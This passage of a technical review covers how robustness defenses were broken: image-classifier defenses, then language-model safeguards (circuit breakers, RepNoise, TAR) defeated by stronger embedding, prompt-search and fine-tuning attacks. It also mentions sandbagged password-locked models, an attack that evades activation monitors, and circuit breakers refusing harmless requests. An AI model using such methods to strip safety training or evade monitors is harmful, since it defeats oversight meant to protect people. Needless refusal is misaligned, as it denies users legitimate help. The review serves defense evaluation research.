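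A third team had apparently "done everything right", and Tramèr and colleagues expected its defense to survive. The defense gave each class its own adversarially trained detector, which rejected pictures that did not look like that class. The team's own test attack was flawed because it tried to raise the scores of the wrong-class detectors in general, when an attacker only has to fool the detector for the class that the classifier has chosen. Targeting one class at a time cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

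Designers could also misread signs of gradient masking. A defense built on error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy even when the attacker was allowed changes large enough to turn every picture gray, which is possible only with masking. Its designers cited the graph of these results as evidence against masking, because accuracy fell quickly at first. Under a normal limit on changes to the picture, the defense's accuracy turned out to be under 5%, compared with the reported 57%.

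### A worked case: k-Winners-Take-All

Most defenses that mask gradients do so by accident. Xiao and two colleagues did it on purpose, with a network that keeps only the largest values in each layer. If $y_j$ is the value of unit $j$, the layer outputs

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a layer keeps its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to 0. If $k$ is 2 and the values are 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, the output is 0.90, 0.50, 0, 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the third value to 0.51, the output becomes 0.90, 0, 0.51, 0, and the next layer magnifies the jump. Combined with adversarial training, this defense reportedly kept 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255.

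The designers had tried gradient attacks and adversarial pictures made on an independently trained copy of the network. They considered the latter the strongest attack that doesn't use the target's gradients. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two copies trained from different starting points can differ greatly internally. Pictures that fool one copy usually fool the other less than half the time, so they are a poor test of a defense that claims 50% accuracy under attack.

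Tramèr and colleagues first ran an ordinary gradient attack for ten times as many steps. The loss jumped up and down instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial pictures only by luck. They then plotted how the network's scores changed as a picture moved slightly in a random direction. The graph had flat stretches with sudden jumps between them, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient reflects only the flat stretch where the picture currently sits, so it can't be used to predict the next jump.

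A staircase has the same problem and suggests the remedy. The function $\lfloor 10x \rfloor / 10$ rounds $x$ down to the nearest tenth, and its slope is zero almost everywhere. But its average height over a window one step wide rises steadily, with a slope of 1. An attacker can likewise follow the slope of the average loss around a picture:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[ L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

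Here $\delta$ is random noise that the attacker adds, although the defense is deterministic. Tramèr and colleagues estimated this slope from thousands of nearby points. Accuracy fell to 0.16% with adversarial training and to 0% without it.

Adversarial training alone would have kept more than 40%. As with thermometer encoding, the added defense had made the model less robust, probably because the attack used in training was again too weak.

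### What a fixed set of attacks can do

Attacks like this take skill and time, and designers have little reason to look hard for flaws in their own work. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a minimum test that anyone could run. It is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to choose, and a picture counts as safe only if all four fail.

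Two of the four are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. One maximizes the usual loss. The other maximizes a ratio of logits, the classifier's raw scores:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The ratio's numerator is the logit of the correct class $y$ minus the highest other logit, and its denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so inflating the logits, as defensive distillation does, doesn't work against it. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 89.48% after gradient search with the usual loss and 0% with the ratio. AutoAttack's third attack looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and the fourth searches randomly without gradients.

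Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. It lowered accuracy below the published figure for all but one, by more than ten points for thirteen and more than thirty points for eight. The remaining model's accuracy differed from its published figure by 0.03 points.

AutoAttack also partly exposed the weakness of k-Winners-Take-All. It cut accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%, but the true figure was close to zero. The random search did better than any of the gradient attacks, which is the second warning sign, so a careful reader of the results would have known to look further.

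Attacks designed by hand are not always stronger than automated ones. ME-Net is a defense that randomly deletes pixels and fills them in again. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 32%, while AutoAttack, with its gradients averaged over the randomness, reduced it to 26.3%. The two teams may not have tested identical models. But Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can be enough, because for any fixed attack someone can build a defense that stops it but is otherwise useless. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defenses that detect and reject suspicious images.

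*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) uses AutoAttack to rank defenses publicly. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimization loop on each image. These are largely the defenses that Athalye's group broke in 2018. The ranking is reliable partly because it leaves out the defenses that are hardest to test. It also flags doubtful-looking results and lists each model's lowest accuracy under any known attack. For the leading CIFAR-10 model in 2021, that was 66.56%, almost the same as the 66.58% under AutoAttack.

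### SABRE, 2024

Peer reviewers were still accepting defenses with basic flaws years later. One example is SABRE, accepted by a leading security conference for 2024, which filters noise out of a picture before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The SABRE paper reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defense.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found clear signs of gradient masking in the SABRE paper's own results. SABRE was apparently 92.66% accurate against attacks allowed to change images enough to turn any of them gray. On a speech task, it was more accurate on attacked recordings (95.68%) than on ordinary ones (83.57%). When Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and pointed it to the relevant results, it identified both problems.

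The cause was in the evaluation code. SABRE's filter had a usable gradient, but the designers had replaced it with the approximation that Athalye's group invented for filters without one. When Carlini restored the real gradient, accuracy fell to 0%.

The designers then revised the code three times. The first revision rounded the pixel values with a smoothed function whose slope pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. Carlini's corrected attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture, though only on a model he had trained himself with the designers' code. The second revision used plain rounding, which made the gradient zero and gave an apparent accuracy of 90%. Accuracy fell to 0% when the attack ignored the rounding during its search. The third revision removed the rounding, and the standard attack raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 4%.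 He doesn't know why the gradients pointed the wrong way, and the designers did not check his adversarial pictures.

Athalye's group wrote in 2018 that a modified defense needs a new adaptive attack. SABRE's designers never tried one, even on the original version of their defense. They replied that they took "adaptive attack" to mean picking the best of several existing attacks for each image, and that they had used AutoAttack. But Croce and Hein had presented AutoAttack as a complement to adaptive attacks. SABRE's designers also considered attacks without gradients outside their threat model, though, as Carlini points out, anyone who can compute a gradient can choose to ignore it.

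### What held up

Adversarial training has survived all of these tests. Most of the strongest defenses since the original CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues have been variations on its method, often with extra training data. AutoAttack reduced that network's accuracy to 44.04%, three points below the figure on record. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a study of the RobustBench models, reports that the leading CIFAR-10 entry keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. About seven years of work therefore added some thirty points, but the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures under attack. None of the 98 models in that ranking dates from after 2024.

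All these figures are upper bounds, since a better attack could lower them. A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within the limit can push accuracy below a certain level.

Randomized smoothing is the best-known way to get such a proof for large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. Moving the original picture slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can change only gradually. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half, the answer cannot change within a straight-line distance of

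$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is 0.58. In practice the tester estimates $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. Gradients play no part in it. The random defenses of 2018 relied on noise to confuse the attacker, but here the noise is part of the definition of the answer, and an attacker gains nothing by averaging over it.

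But the protection is limited. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the picture a distance of 1.74, three times the radius in the example. More noise increases the radius but makes the pictures harder to recognize. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that certified defenses could not yet match adversarial training against large changes on CIFAR-10, and *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) still described them as behind.

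On handwritten digits, proofs and attacks give nearly the same measure of robustness. Croce and Hein tested a network that came with a different kind of proof, covering changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel. The proof guaranteed at least 93.32% accuracy on the test digits, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true worst-case figure lies between the two. Even this guarantee covers only the digits that were checked. Such proofs don't extend to new images, as Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019.

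## Circuit breakers: retrained representations against optimized inputs

Among weight-level defenses for language models, circuit breakers most resemble the image defenses, because the safeguard is in the trained weights and in most tests the attacker changes only the model's input. Zou, Phan and colleagues presented the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) as a way out of the cycle of attack and patch. A month later, an improved attack got harmful answers from the protected models every time.

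### Turning harmful activations aside

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Ordinary safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but the model can still produce the activations that lead to a harmful answer if someone gets past the refusal. Zou and colleagues tried to disrupt those activations so that a harmful answer would become incoherent as the model began to write it.

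Their training uses two sets of text, one harmful and one benign, and a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Let $r_{\text{orig}}(x)$ be the original model's activations on a text $x$, and $r_{\text{cb}}(x)$ those of the model in training. On a harmful text $x_s$, the loss is

$$L_s = \max\left(0,\ \cos\left(r_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\ r_{\text{cb}}(x_s)\right)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose there were only two activations, with original values (1, 0). A model that still produced (1, 0) would have a loss of 1, one that produced (0.6, 0.8) would have a loss of 0.6, and one that produced (0, 1), or anything at a wider angle to the original, would have a loss of 0.

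On a benign text $x_r$, the loss is the distance between the old and new activations, which keeps ordinary behavior in place:

$$L_r = \left\| r_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - r_{\text{cb}}(x_r) \right\|_2$$

Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses. Nearly all the weight is on $L_s$ at first, and the two have equal weight by the end. The whole procedure took 20 minutes on one GPU.

A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely produces the activations that this training has to change, so for such models the designers removed the request from the harmful examples and kept only the answer.

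Zou and colleagues argued that the method doesn't depend on the attack, because the model has to pass through the same internal states to write the harmful answer whatever the prompt. A defender could therefore block those states without foreseeing the prompt. But the loss only covers the texts in the training set, so some other input might still lead to the same answer through activations the training never changed.

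### The first results

Zou and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The figures are the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

| What the attacker does | Llama 3 | With circuit breakers | Mistral | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
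| Has another language model rewrite the prompt | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| Adds text optimized with gradients | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Supplies the opening words of the answer | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Optimizes the input embeddings | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| Shifts the activations directly | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| Average of all ten conditions tested | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

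An embedding is the list of numbers that a model looks up for a token before its first layer. Someone typing a prompt can only use the embeddings of real tokens, but someone who runs the model can feed in any numbers. That makes the search for a jailbreak continuous, like a search over pixel values.

The protection seemed to reduce performance very little. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, went from 8.05 to 8.00, while a Mistral model adversarially trained against gradient-optimized text dropped from 7.60 to 6.00. The Mistral model resisted attacks using such text slightly better than circuit breakers did, with a 7.8% attack success rate, but its average rate over all the conditions was 31.7%.

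Zou and colleagues ran one experiment that closely resembled earlier adversarial attacks on image models. They gave a model that accepts pictures a harmful request along with an image altered by projected gradient descent. The model complied 91.0% of the time without circuit breakers and 14.3% of the time with them.

A blog post, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, found that circuit breakers raised Llama's refusals from 4% to 38.5% on a benchmark of harmless requests that look suspicious. Zou and colleagues had measured a smaller rise, from 2.2% to 6.2%, on ordinary user conversations. Part of the apparent robustness may therefore come from the model refusing more readily. In the discussion of the post, one of its contributors gave the example of a Covid patient who asked for treatment "without breaking the law" and got a refusal.

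### The same attack, run better

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made three changes to the attack on input embeddings while keeping the same threat model. An intermediate version raised the attack's success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on the protected Mistral model and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama. The full version reached 100% on both.

The attack also reached a 100% success rate on the same models without circuit breakers, so by this measure the defense gave no protection. The protected models may still have been somewhat harder to break, as the distilled image networks were, but a success rate capped at 100% wouldn't show that difference.

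Zou and colleagues had called the embedding attack "unrealistically strong" for language models. That objection is fair for a company that accepts only text from its users, but it doesn't apply to a developer who publishes the weights. Schwinn and Geisler themselves regard the attack as a sanity check that matters mostly for open-weight models.

### Masking or a weak first test

The first test was weak. Schwinn and Geisler succeeded with a better-run search over the same embeddings. They did not have to replace a broken gradient or average over randomness, as Athalye's group did in 2018, so the gradient must have been usable. The closest parallel in image models is the group of networks that Tramèr and colleagues broke mostly with larger steps and longer runs.

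The original results also showed one of the five warning signs from 2018, because an attack that doesn't use gradients outperformed one that does. On the unprotected Mistral model, the gradient-based attack, which optimizes the embeddings, succeeded 92.1% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the gradient-free attack, which has another model rewrite the prompt. With circuit breakers, the gradient-based attack succeeded 15.7% of the time and the gradient-free attack 23.3%.

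A likely reason is that the gradient attacks usually try to make the model begin with a fixed phrase of agreement, on the assumption that the harmful answer will follow. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail even without a special defense. In one example, the search made a model more than 60% likely to open with the chosen phrase, but the model then continued harmlessly. Circuit breakers make this kind of failure more likely because they disrupt the answer after it has started.

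This is gradient masking in the broad sense. The gradient is accurate, but the quantity being optimized no longer tracks harm. Geisler and colleagues changed the attack's objective to the harmfulness of the model's actual replies. With text prompts, the attack's success rate rose from 2% to 23% against the protected Llama model and from 35% to 73% against the unprotected one.

Circuit breakers seemed to stop about 94% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked under the old goal, and about 69% under the new one. Geisler and colleagues then took the requests on which they had already beaten the unprotected model, used its harmful answers to guide the search, and reached 50% success against the protected model. So circuit breakers did make text attacks harder at this level of effort, though much less than the first test suggested. Some of the successes may also be less useful to an attacker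 than the success rates suggest, because the protected model often began to stutter late in its answers.

### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

Gradient search is a weaker test on text than on images because tokens are discrete and a small change of wording can alter a reply unpredictably. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable. They mostly used attacks that propose whole prompts and improve them based on the model's responses. One of these attacks uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the prompts, and another uses evolutionary search. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

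They attacked twelve published defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nine of the defenses work outside the protected model's weights, by adding instructions to the prompt, filtering text, or running a hidden check for interference. The automated attack got past the most resistant of these, a filter called PIGuard, 71% of the time.

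Developers had trained the other three into the weights:

- **Circuit breakers:** the attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests.
- **StruQ:** this defense trains a model to ignore instructions planted in the documents it processes. The attack succeeded in every case tested.
- **MetaSecAlign:** this has the same purpose, for models that use tools. Success rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96%.

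The attack on circuit breakers used the protected model's replies, its output probabilities and a judge's ratings of harmfulness, but not the model's gradients. Ordinary text could therefore elicit the harmful answers, so the objection that embedding attacks are unrealistic doesn't apply. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, which guards against the judge rating broken text as a harmful answer. However, they gave the attacker a large computing budget because they were testing whether each defense could fail, not how much effort that took.

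They compare the three trained defenses to adversarially training image models against a fixed or weak attack. The comparison fits StruQ better than circuit breakers, whose designers trained on harmful text rather than attack prompts. But unlike the method of Mądry and colleagues, circuit-breaker training never includes a search for inputs that bypass the current version of the defense.

### Findings from 2026

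Later work on defenses of this kind largely accepts these results. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which re-evaluates another activation-based defense, treats the 100% attack success against circuit breakers as part of the standard for new defenses. It also cites an attack by Bailey and colleagues that searches for both a harmful reply and harmless-looking activations. This attack evades monitors that read thousands of activation values at once.

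Zou and colleagues also tried an alternative, a small classifier that reads the activations and stops the reply when it detects harm. On Llama, it let through 6.8% of attacks on average, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers, but none of those attacks targeted the classifier. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that current methods offer "bounded rather than absolute robustness" against strong attackers.

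*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a result more favorable to circuit breakers. Its experiments use models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Applying the same fixed change to the activations on every prompt recovered 99% of the hidden ability in an ordinary locked model. After circuit-breaker training, this method recovered nothing, and no other method tried recovered more than 19%. But the paper describes the ability as "gated, not destroyed", and says that attacks fitted to each input do break circuit breakers. On a circuit-broken model released by another team, the fixed change recovered 97% by raw score, but made the model's text much less coherent.

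### The value of stopping common attacks

Defenders can reply that few attackers will train a language model to break another one. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen published attacks against Llama and Mistral models with and without circuit breakers. The defense cut the success rate by more than half in 22 of the 26 combinations of attack and model, and by between 23% and 47% in the other four. One of its weakest results, on Llama, was against an attack that leads up to the harmful request over several turns. Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations.

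Circuit breakers also added no tokens or memory use and only about 0.2 seconds of delay. In the same comparison, a separate filter that reads the model's hidden states stopped more attacks, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave the filter out.

In the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one commenter wanted to judge circuit breakers by how much work they add for an attacker, and would call it a very strong result if attackers needed four times as many runs per success and still succeeded inconsistently. Another replied that a single easy break is already informative for a method meant to withstand attack. A third pointed out that someone had jailbroken Cygnet in three hours. Cygnet, a model that combines circuit breakers with other safety training, had given no harmful answers in nine of the ten conditions in the original tests.

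Making attacks take more work helps a company that can watch for attempts and respond. It helps less once the weights are public, because a prompt that works on one copy works on all of them. Attackers can also fine-tune the model instead of searching for prompts. One of the post's contributors said in the same discussion that "fine-tuning is all you need" to get unfiltered output from an open model, so resistance to prompts makes the attacker's job harder only if fine-tuning is hard too.

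## Representation noising and TAR under repeated fine-tuning

Two groups tried to make fine-tuning attacks fail. In *Representation Noising* (RepNoise), Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) trained a model so that harmful text would produce little more than random noise in its activations. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) removed hazardous knowledge from a model and then trained it against simulated fine-tuning attacks, a method they called tampering attack resistance (TAR). Both groups reported strong protection and released models that others could test.

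Qi, Wei and colleagues then reran the original attacks with the training examples in a different order each time, and broke both defenses within five attempts (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). The group included Nicholas Carlini, who had broken many of the image defenses, and Peter Henderson, who in 2023 had proposed an early method for making small language models resist harmful fine-tuning.

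### How RepNoise works

Rosati and colleagues started from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves a model's harmful representations in place and routes around them, which would explain why fine-tuning brings the behavior back so quickly. RepNoise is meant to remove the information itself. Its loss has three parts:

$$L_{\text{RepNoise}} = L_{\text{harmless}} - \beta\, L_{\text{harmful}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{noise}}$$

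The first two are the usual language-model loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. Because of the minus sign, training keeps the model good at predicting harmless text and makes it bad at predicting harmful answers. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The third part is

$$L_{\text{noise}} = \mathrm{KL}\left(p(z \mid x)\ \|\ \mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

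where $z$ stands for the activations on a harmful text $x$, $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is standard normal noise, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. For a single activation that varies around an average $m$ with a standard deviation of 1, it equals $m^2/2$. Suppose one harmful text gives values around 3 and another gives values around −3. Each has a loss of 4.5, and a later layer can easily tell the two texts apart. Training pushes both averages toward 0, where the loss is 0 and the texts look the same. In practice the designers used a related measure that is easier to estimate from samples, and they applied it layer by layer.

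The argument for representation noising is that if an early layer loses some information about its input, no later layer can recover it. But this holds only while the weights stay fixed, and an attacker who fine-tunes the model can change the early layers too. Rosati and colleagues try to address this problem with a theorem about how likely training is to move the model from the released weights to harmful ones. To get a usable formula, they set one term, the divergence of the gradients along the path, to zero, and they concede in their appendix that this term might play a major role. Rosati's group concluded in 2026 that removing information does not certify tamper resistance.

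### The first RepNoise results

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on harmful questions with compliant answers. They varied the number of examples and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A separate classifier then scored the model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). These are the results at the lowest and highest of the three learning rates:

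| Model | Before attack | Lowest rate, 1,000 examples | Lowest rate, 10,000 | Highest rate, 1,000 | Highest rate, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

According to Qi and colleagues, the claim was that the model's refusal rate stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The defense also protected against types of harm left out of its training. It seemed to barely reduce the model's usefulness, since the model kept its scores on general tests and learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the undefended model.

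RepNoise's designers examined the model's internals for evidence that the harmful information had been removed. When they froze the first ten layers during defense training, RepNoise gave no protection, so it evidently depended on changing those layers. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones by their activations. The probe did worse on the RepNoise model than on the original, and it did no better after the RepNoise model was attacked.

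That last result is weaker than it looks, because harmful fine-tuning in the same experiments did not raise the probe's accuracy on the undefended model either, even though it made that model far more harmful. A model can therefore become more harmful without any rise in the probe's accuracy.

Rosati and colleagues reported that RepNoise could still be defeated by higher learning rates, more data, or attack data drawn from a different collection of harmful questions. They wrote that "it should not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence". Tamirisa and colleagues had also compared RepNoise with TAR. After their fine-tuning attacks, a RepNoise model gave harmful answers to 74.5% of test requests, compared with 72.5% for a newer Llama model with only ordinary refusal training.

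### How TAR works

TAR's main target is knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its first stage is an unlearning method called random mapping, which minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[1 - \cos\left(h_\theta(x),\ r(x)\right)\right] + L(\theta; D_{\text{retain}})$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the activations on a text $x$ from the forget set, which covers the subject the model should forget. $r(x)$ is a set of fixed random vectors, one per token. The first term is 0 when the activations point in exactly the same directions as the random vectors. The second term is the ordinary loss on a retain set of text that the model should still handle.

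Random mapping alone brought a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters down to 27.3% on the WMDP biology questions. Guessing gives 25%, because each question has four options, and the undefended model scored 70.5%. But fine-tuning attacks raised the score back to 61.6% on average, so the second stage trains the model against such attacks:

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{A}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

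$A(\theta)$ is the model's weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack $A$, and $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attack has failed. The $\lambda$ coefficients set the balance between the terms. The formula resembles the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, but with changes to the model's weights instead of to an image. Mądry and colleagues also searched for the worst change within a limit, whereas TAR averages over a few chosen attacks. For biology, it used six attacks of 64 steps each.

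Adjusting $\theta$ exactly would require working out how each weight affects the outcome of all 64 steps, which takes too much computation for a large model. TAR instead treats the attack as adding a fixed amount to each weight. If a weight starts at 2.0 and the simulated attack lowers it to 1.7, TAR finds the direction in which $L_{\text{TR}}$ falls at 1.7 and moves the original 2.0 that way. Athalye's group used a similar shortcut to attack image defenses, treating a filter's slope as 1.

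The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ turned out to matter a great deal. Earlier work had simply tried to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the simulated attacker's loss shot up for the first few steps but was low again later. They wanted it to stay high throughout, so for hazardous knowledge they chose to maximize entropy after the attack:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

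where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$. Entropy is highest when the model considers all of its 128,256 tokens equally likely. The attacker's loss is then $\log 128{,}256$, or about 11.76, whatever the text, and the model has in effect no idea what comes next.

This seemed to keep working far beyond the 64 steps used in training. In one test attack on biology, the loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps. The same attack on a model with a different unlearning method took fewer than 20 steps to lower the loss to a level at which knowledge usually returns. Longer simulated attacks produced longer plateaus, which suggested that a developer could get more protection by using more computing.

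Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 fine-tuning attacks, of which most ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. The average biology score after an attack was 31.3%, compared with 57.2% for the best of the other methods. They also built a version that protects refusals instead of removing knowledge, but its gains were much smaller. After fine-tuning, it gave harmful answers to 63.9% of test requests.

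### The same attacks, five times

Qi and colleagues mostly tested attacks that the designers had claimed their defenses could resist. They used the released models and started from the designers' code. The RepNoise code kept the training examples in the same order and always picked the model's most likely reply, so every run of an attack gave the same result. When they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the published scores fell within the range of their results. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the RepNoise model about as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack.

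TAR failed in the same way. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on a TAR model that started at about 25% on the biology questions. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. In the repeated tests, each attack raised the score above 60% in its best of five runs.

Picking the best of several runs exaggerates an attack's success very little here, because the biology test has 1,273 questions and pure guessing would vary by only about 1.2 percentage points from one run to the next. An attacker with the weights can also fine-tune several copies and keep whichever works. If one run in three succeeds, five runs give an 87% chance of at least one success.

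The results also depended on the attack code. The RepNoise attack partly trained the model to predict the meaningless padding that fills short examples up to a common length. Qi and colleagues wrote their own version with a widely used training library and computed the loss only on the answers. Their attack succeeded more consistently and left the RepNoise model as vulnerable as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR also became more reliable with that library.

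Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the items in the original RepNoise test appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. It isn't obvious whether this overlap favored the defense or the attack. With three separate sets of questions, they found no significant difference between the model with RepNoise and the one without it.

### The average and the weakest point

Tamirisa and colleagues had already reported that TAR did not stop attacks using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices to add to them. Two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, and both largely restored the biology score. The main results table did not show this separately because it gave only the average over all 28. The paper suggested that later work could easily fix the weakness.

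Such an average depends on which attacks the tester includes. For biology, 20 of the 28 attacks fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA. Suppose 26 attacks leave the score at 25% and two bring it back to 70%. The average is 28%, which looks like almost complete protection, but an attacker who knew the results would use one of the two that work. Qi and colleagues argue for more emphasis on the worst case, which is also the figure a defender needs when attackers can choose their method.

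The LoRA result should have been a warning for another reason. An attacker can merge LoRA's small matrices into the original weights, so full fine-tuning could also produce any model that LoRA produces. If LoRA finds a harmful version of the model and full fine-tuning does not, the full fine-tuning search has failed to find a solution within its reach. In the image work, Papernot and colleagues saw the same pattern when adversarial pictures from a substitute network succeeded more often than a direct attack.

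### Exploding gradients in the first steps

Two of the original attacks on TAR still failed in some runs. Qi and colleagues found that in the first few steps of these runs, the gradients were extremely large and the attacker's loss jumped. They suspected that these gradients caused big, unintended changes to the weights and broke the model before it could relearn anything.

If that was right, an attack that kept the early steps small should do better. Qi and colleagues changed the step-size schedule so that training began with smaller steps, keeping the data and the number of steps the same. Most of the jump disappeared, the loss fell smoothly to almost zero, and the attack consistently recovered most of the biology score. The change required no noticeable extra computing. The six simulated attacks used in TAR's biology training had all begun at the full step size.

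Gradient descent can fail on a steep loss even when it moves in the right direction, as a model with one weight shows. Suppose the attacker's loss is $50\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$, and the search starts at $\theta = 1$. The slope is $100\theta$. If each step subtracts 0.1 times the slope, the weight goes from 1 to −9, then to 81, and keeps moving further from 0. If each step subtracts 0.005 times the slope, the weight goes to 0.5, then 0.25, and soon gets close to 0.

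Gradients exploded in the image defenses of 2018 for a different reason, the long repair processes used by methods like Defense-GAN. Athalye's group had to find a substitute for the gradient there, but the ordinary gradient appears to be good enough against TAR once the steps are short.

An overshoot also does more damage in fine-tuning than in an attack on an image. Projected gradient descent moves an image no further when the gradient is huge than when it is small. In fine-tuning, a bad step damages the model, and the next step starts from that damaged model. A few unstable steps could therefore give TAR a lot of apparent protection. This is still masking in the sense used for images, because a search that avoided the instability could reach the knowledge.

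The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. Qi and colleagues measured the large gradients and correctly predicted what would get around them. But the new schedule changed two things at once, starting more gently and shrinking the steps later on. Qi and colleagues say only that TAR "may rely" on the instability, and their measurements come from one released model in one subject area. The attacks also used an optimizer that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a huge gradient doesn't automatically produce a huge step. The loss may be so steep around the released weights that even a step of normal size overshoots.

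Tamirisa and colleagues explain the failed attacks differently. In the attack with the long plateau, the model's entropy stayed near its maximum for about the first 200 steps. TAR trains for this, so they took it as proof that the method was working as intended. The two explanations may describe the same event, in which the first steps push the model into a state where it assigns almost every token the same probability. The early jump that Qi and colleagues found also looks a lot like the problem that led Tamirisa and colleagues to choose entropy.

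Qi and colleagues did not trace RepNoise's partial success to a problem with the gradients. RepNoise's results varied widely between runs, but that alone doesn't show there was such a problem.

### Getting knowledge back from harmless text

Representation noising and TAR are both meant to remove harmful knowledge from a model. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on harmless text that did not contain that knowledge, since such training could not restore it if it had been removed.

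Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 examples, none of which contained a harmful request, largely restored its willingness to answer harmful questions. This happened in two experiments. In one, the examples gave the model a new, very obedient persona. In the other, they were ordinary questions and answers, selected because earlier work had found that such examples weaken safety training. Training repeated the 100 examples many times, so it used about as much compute as the original attacks.

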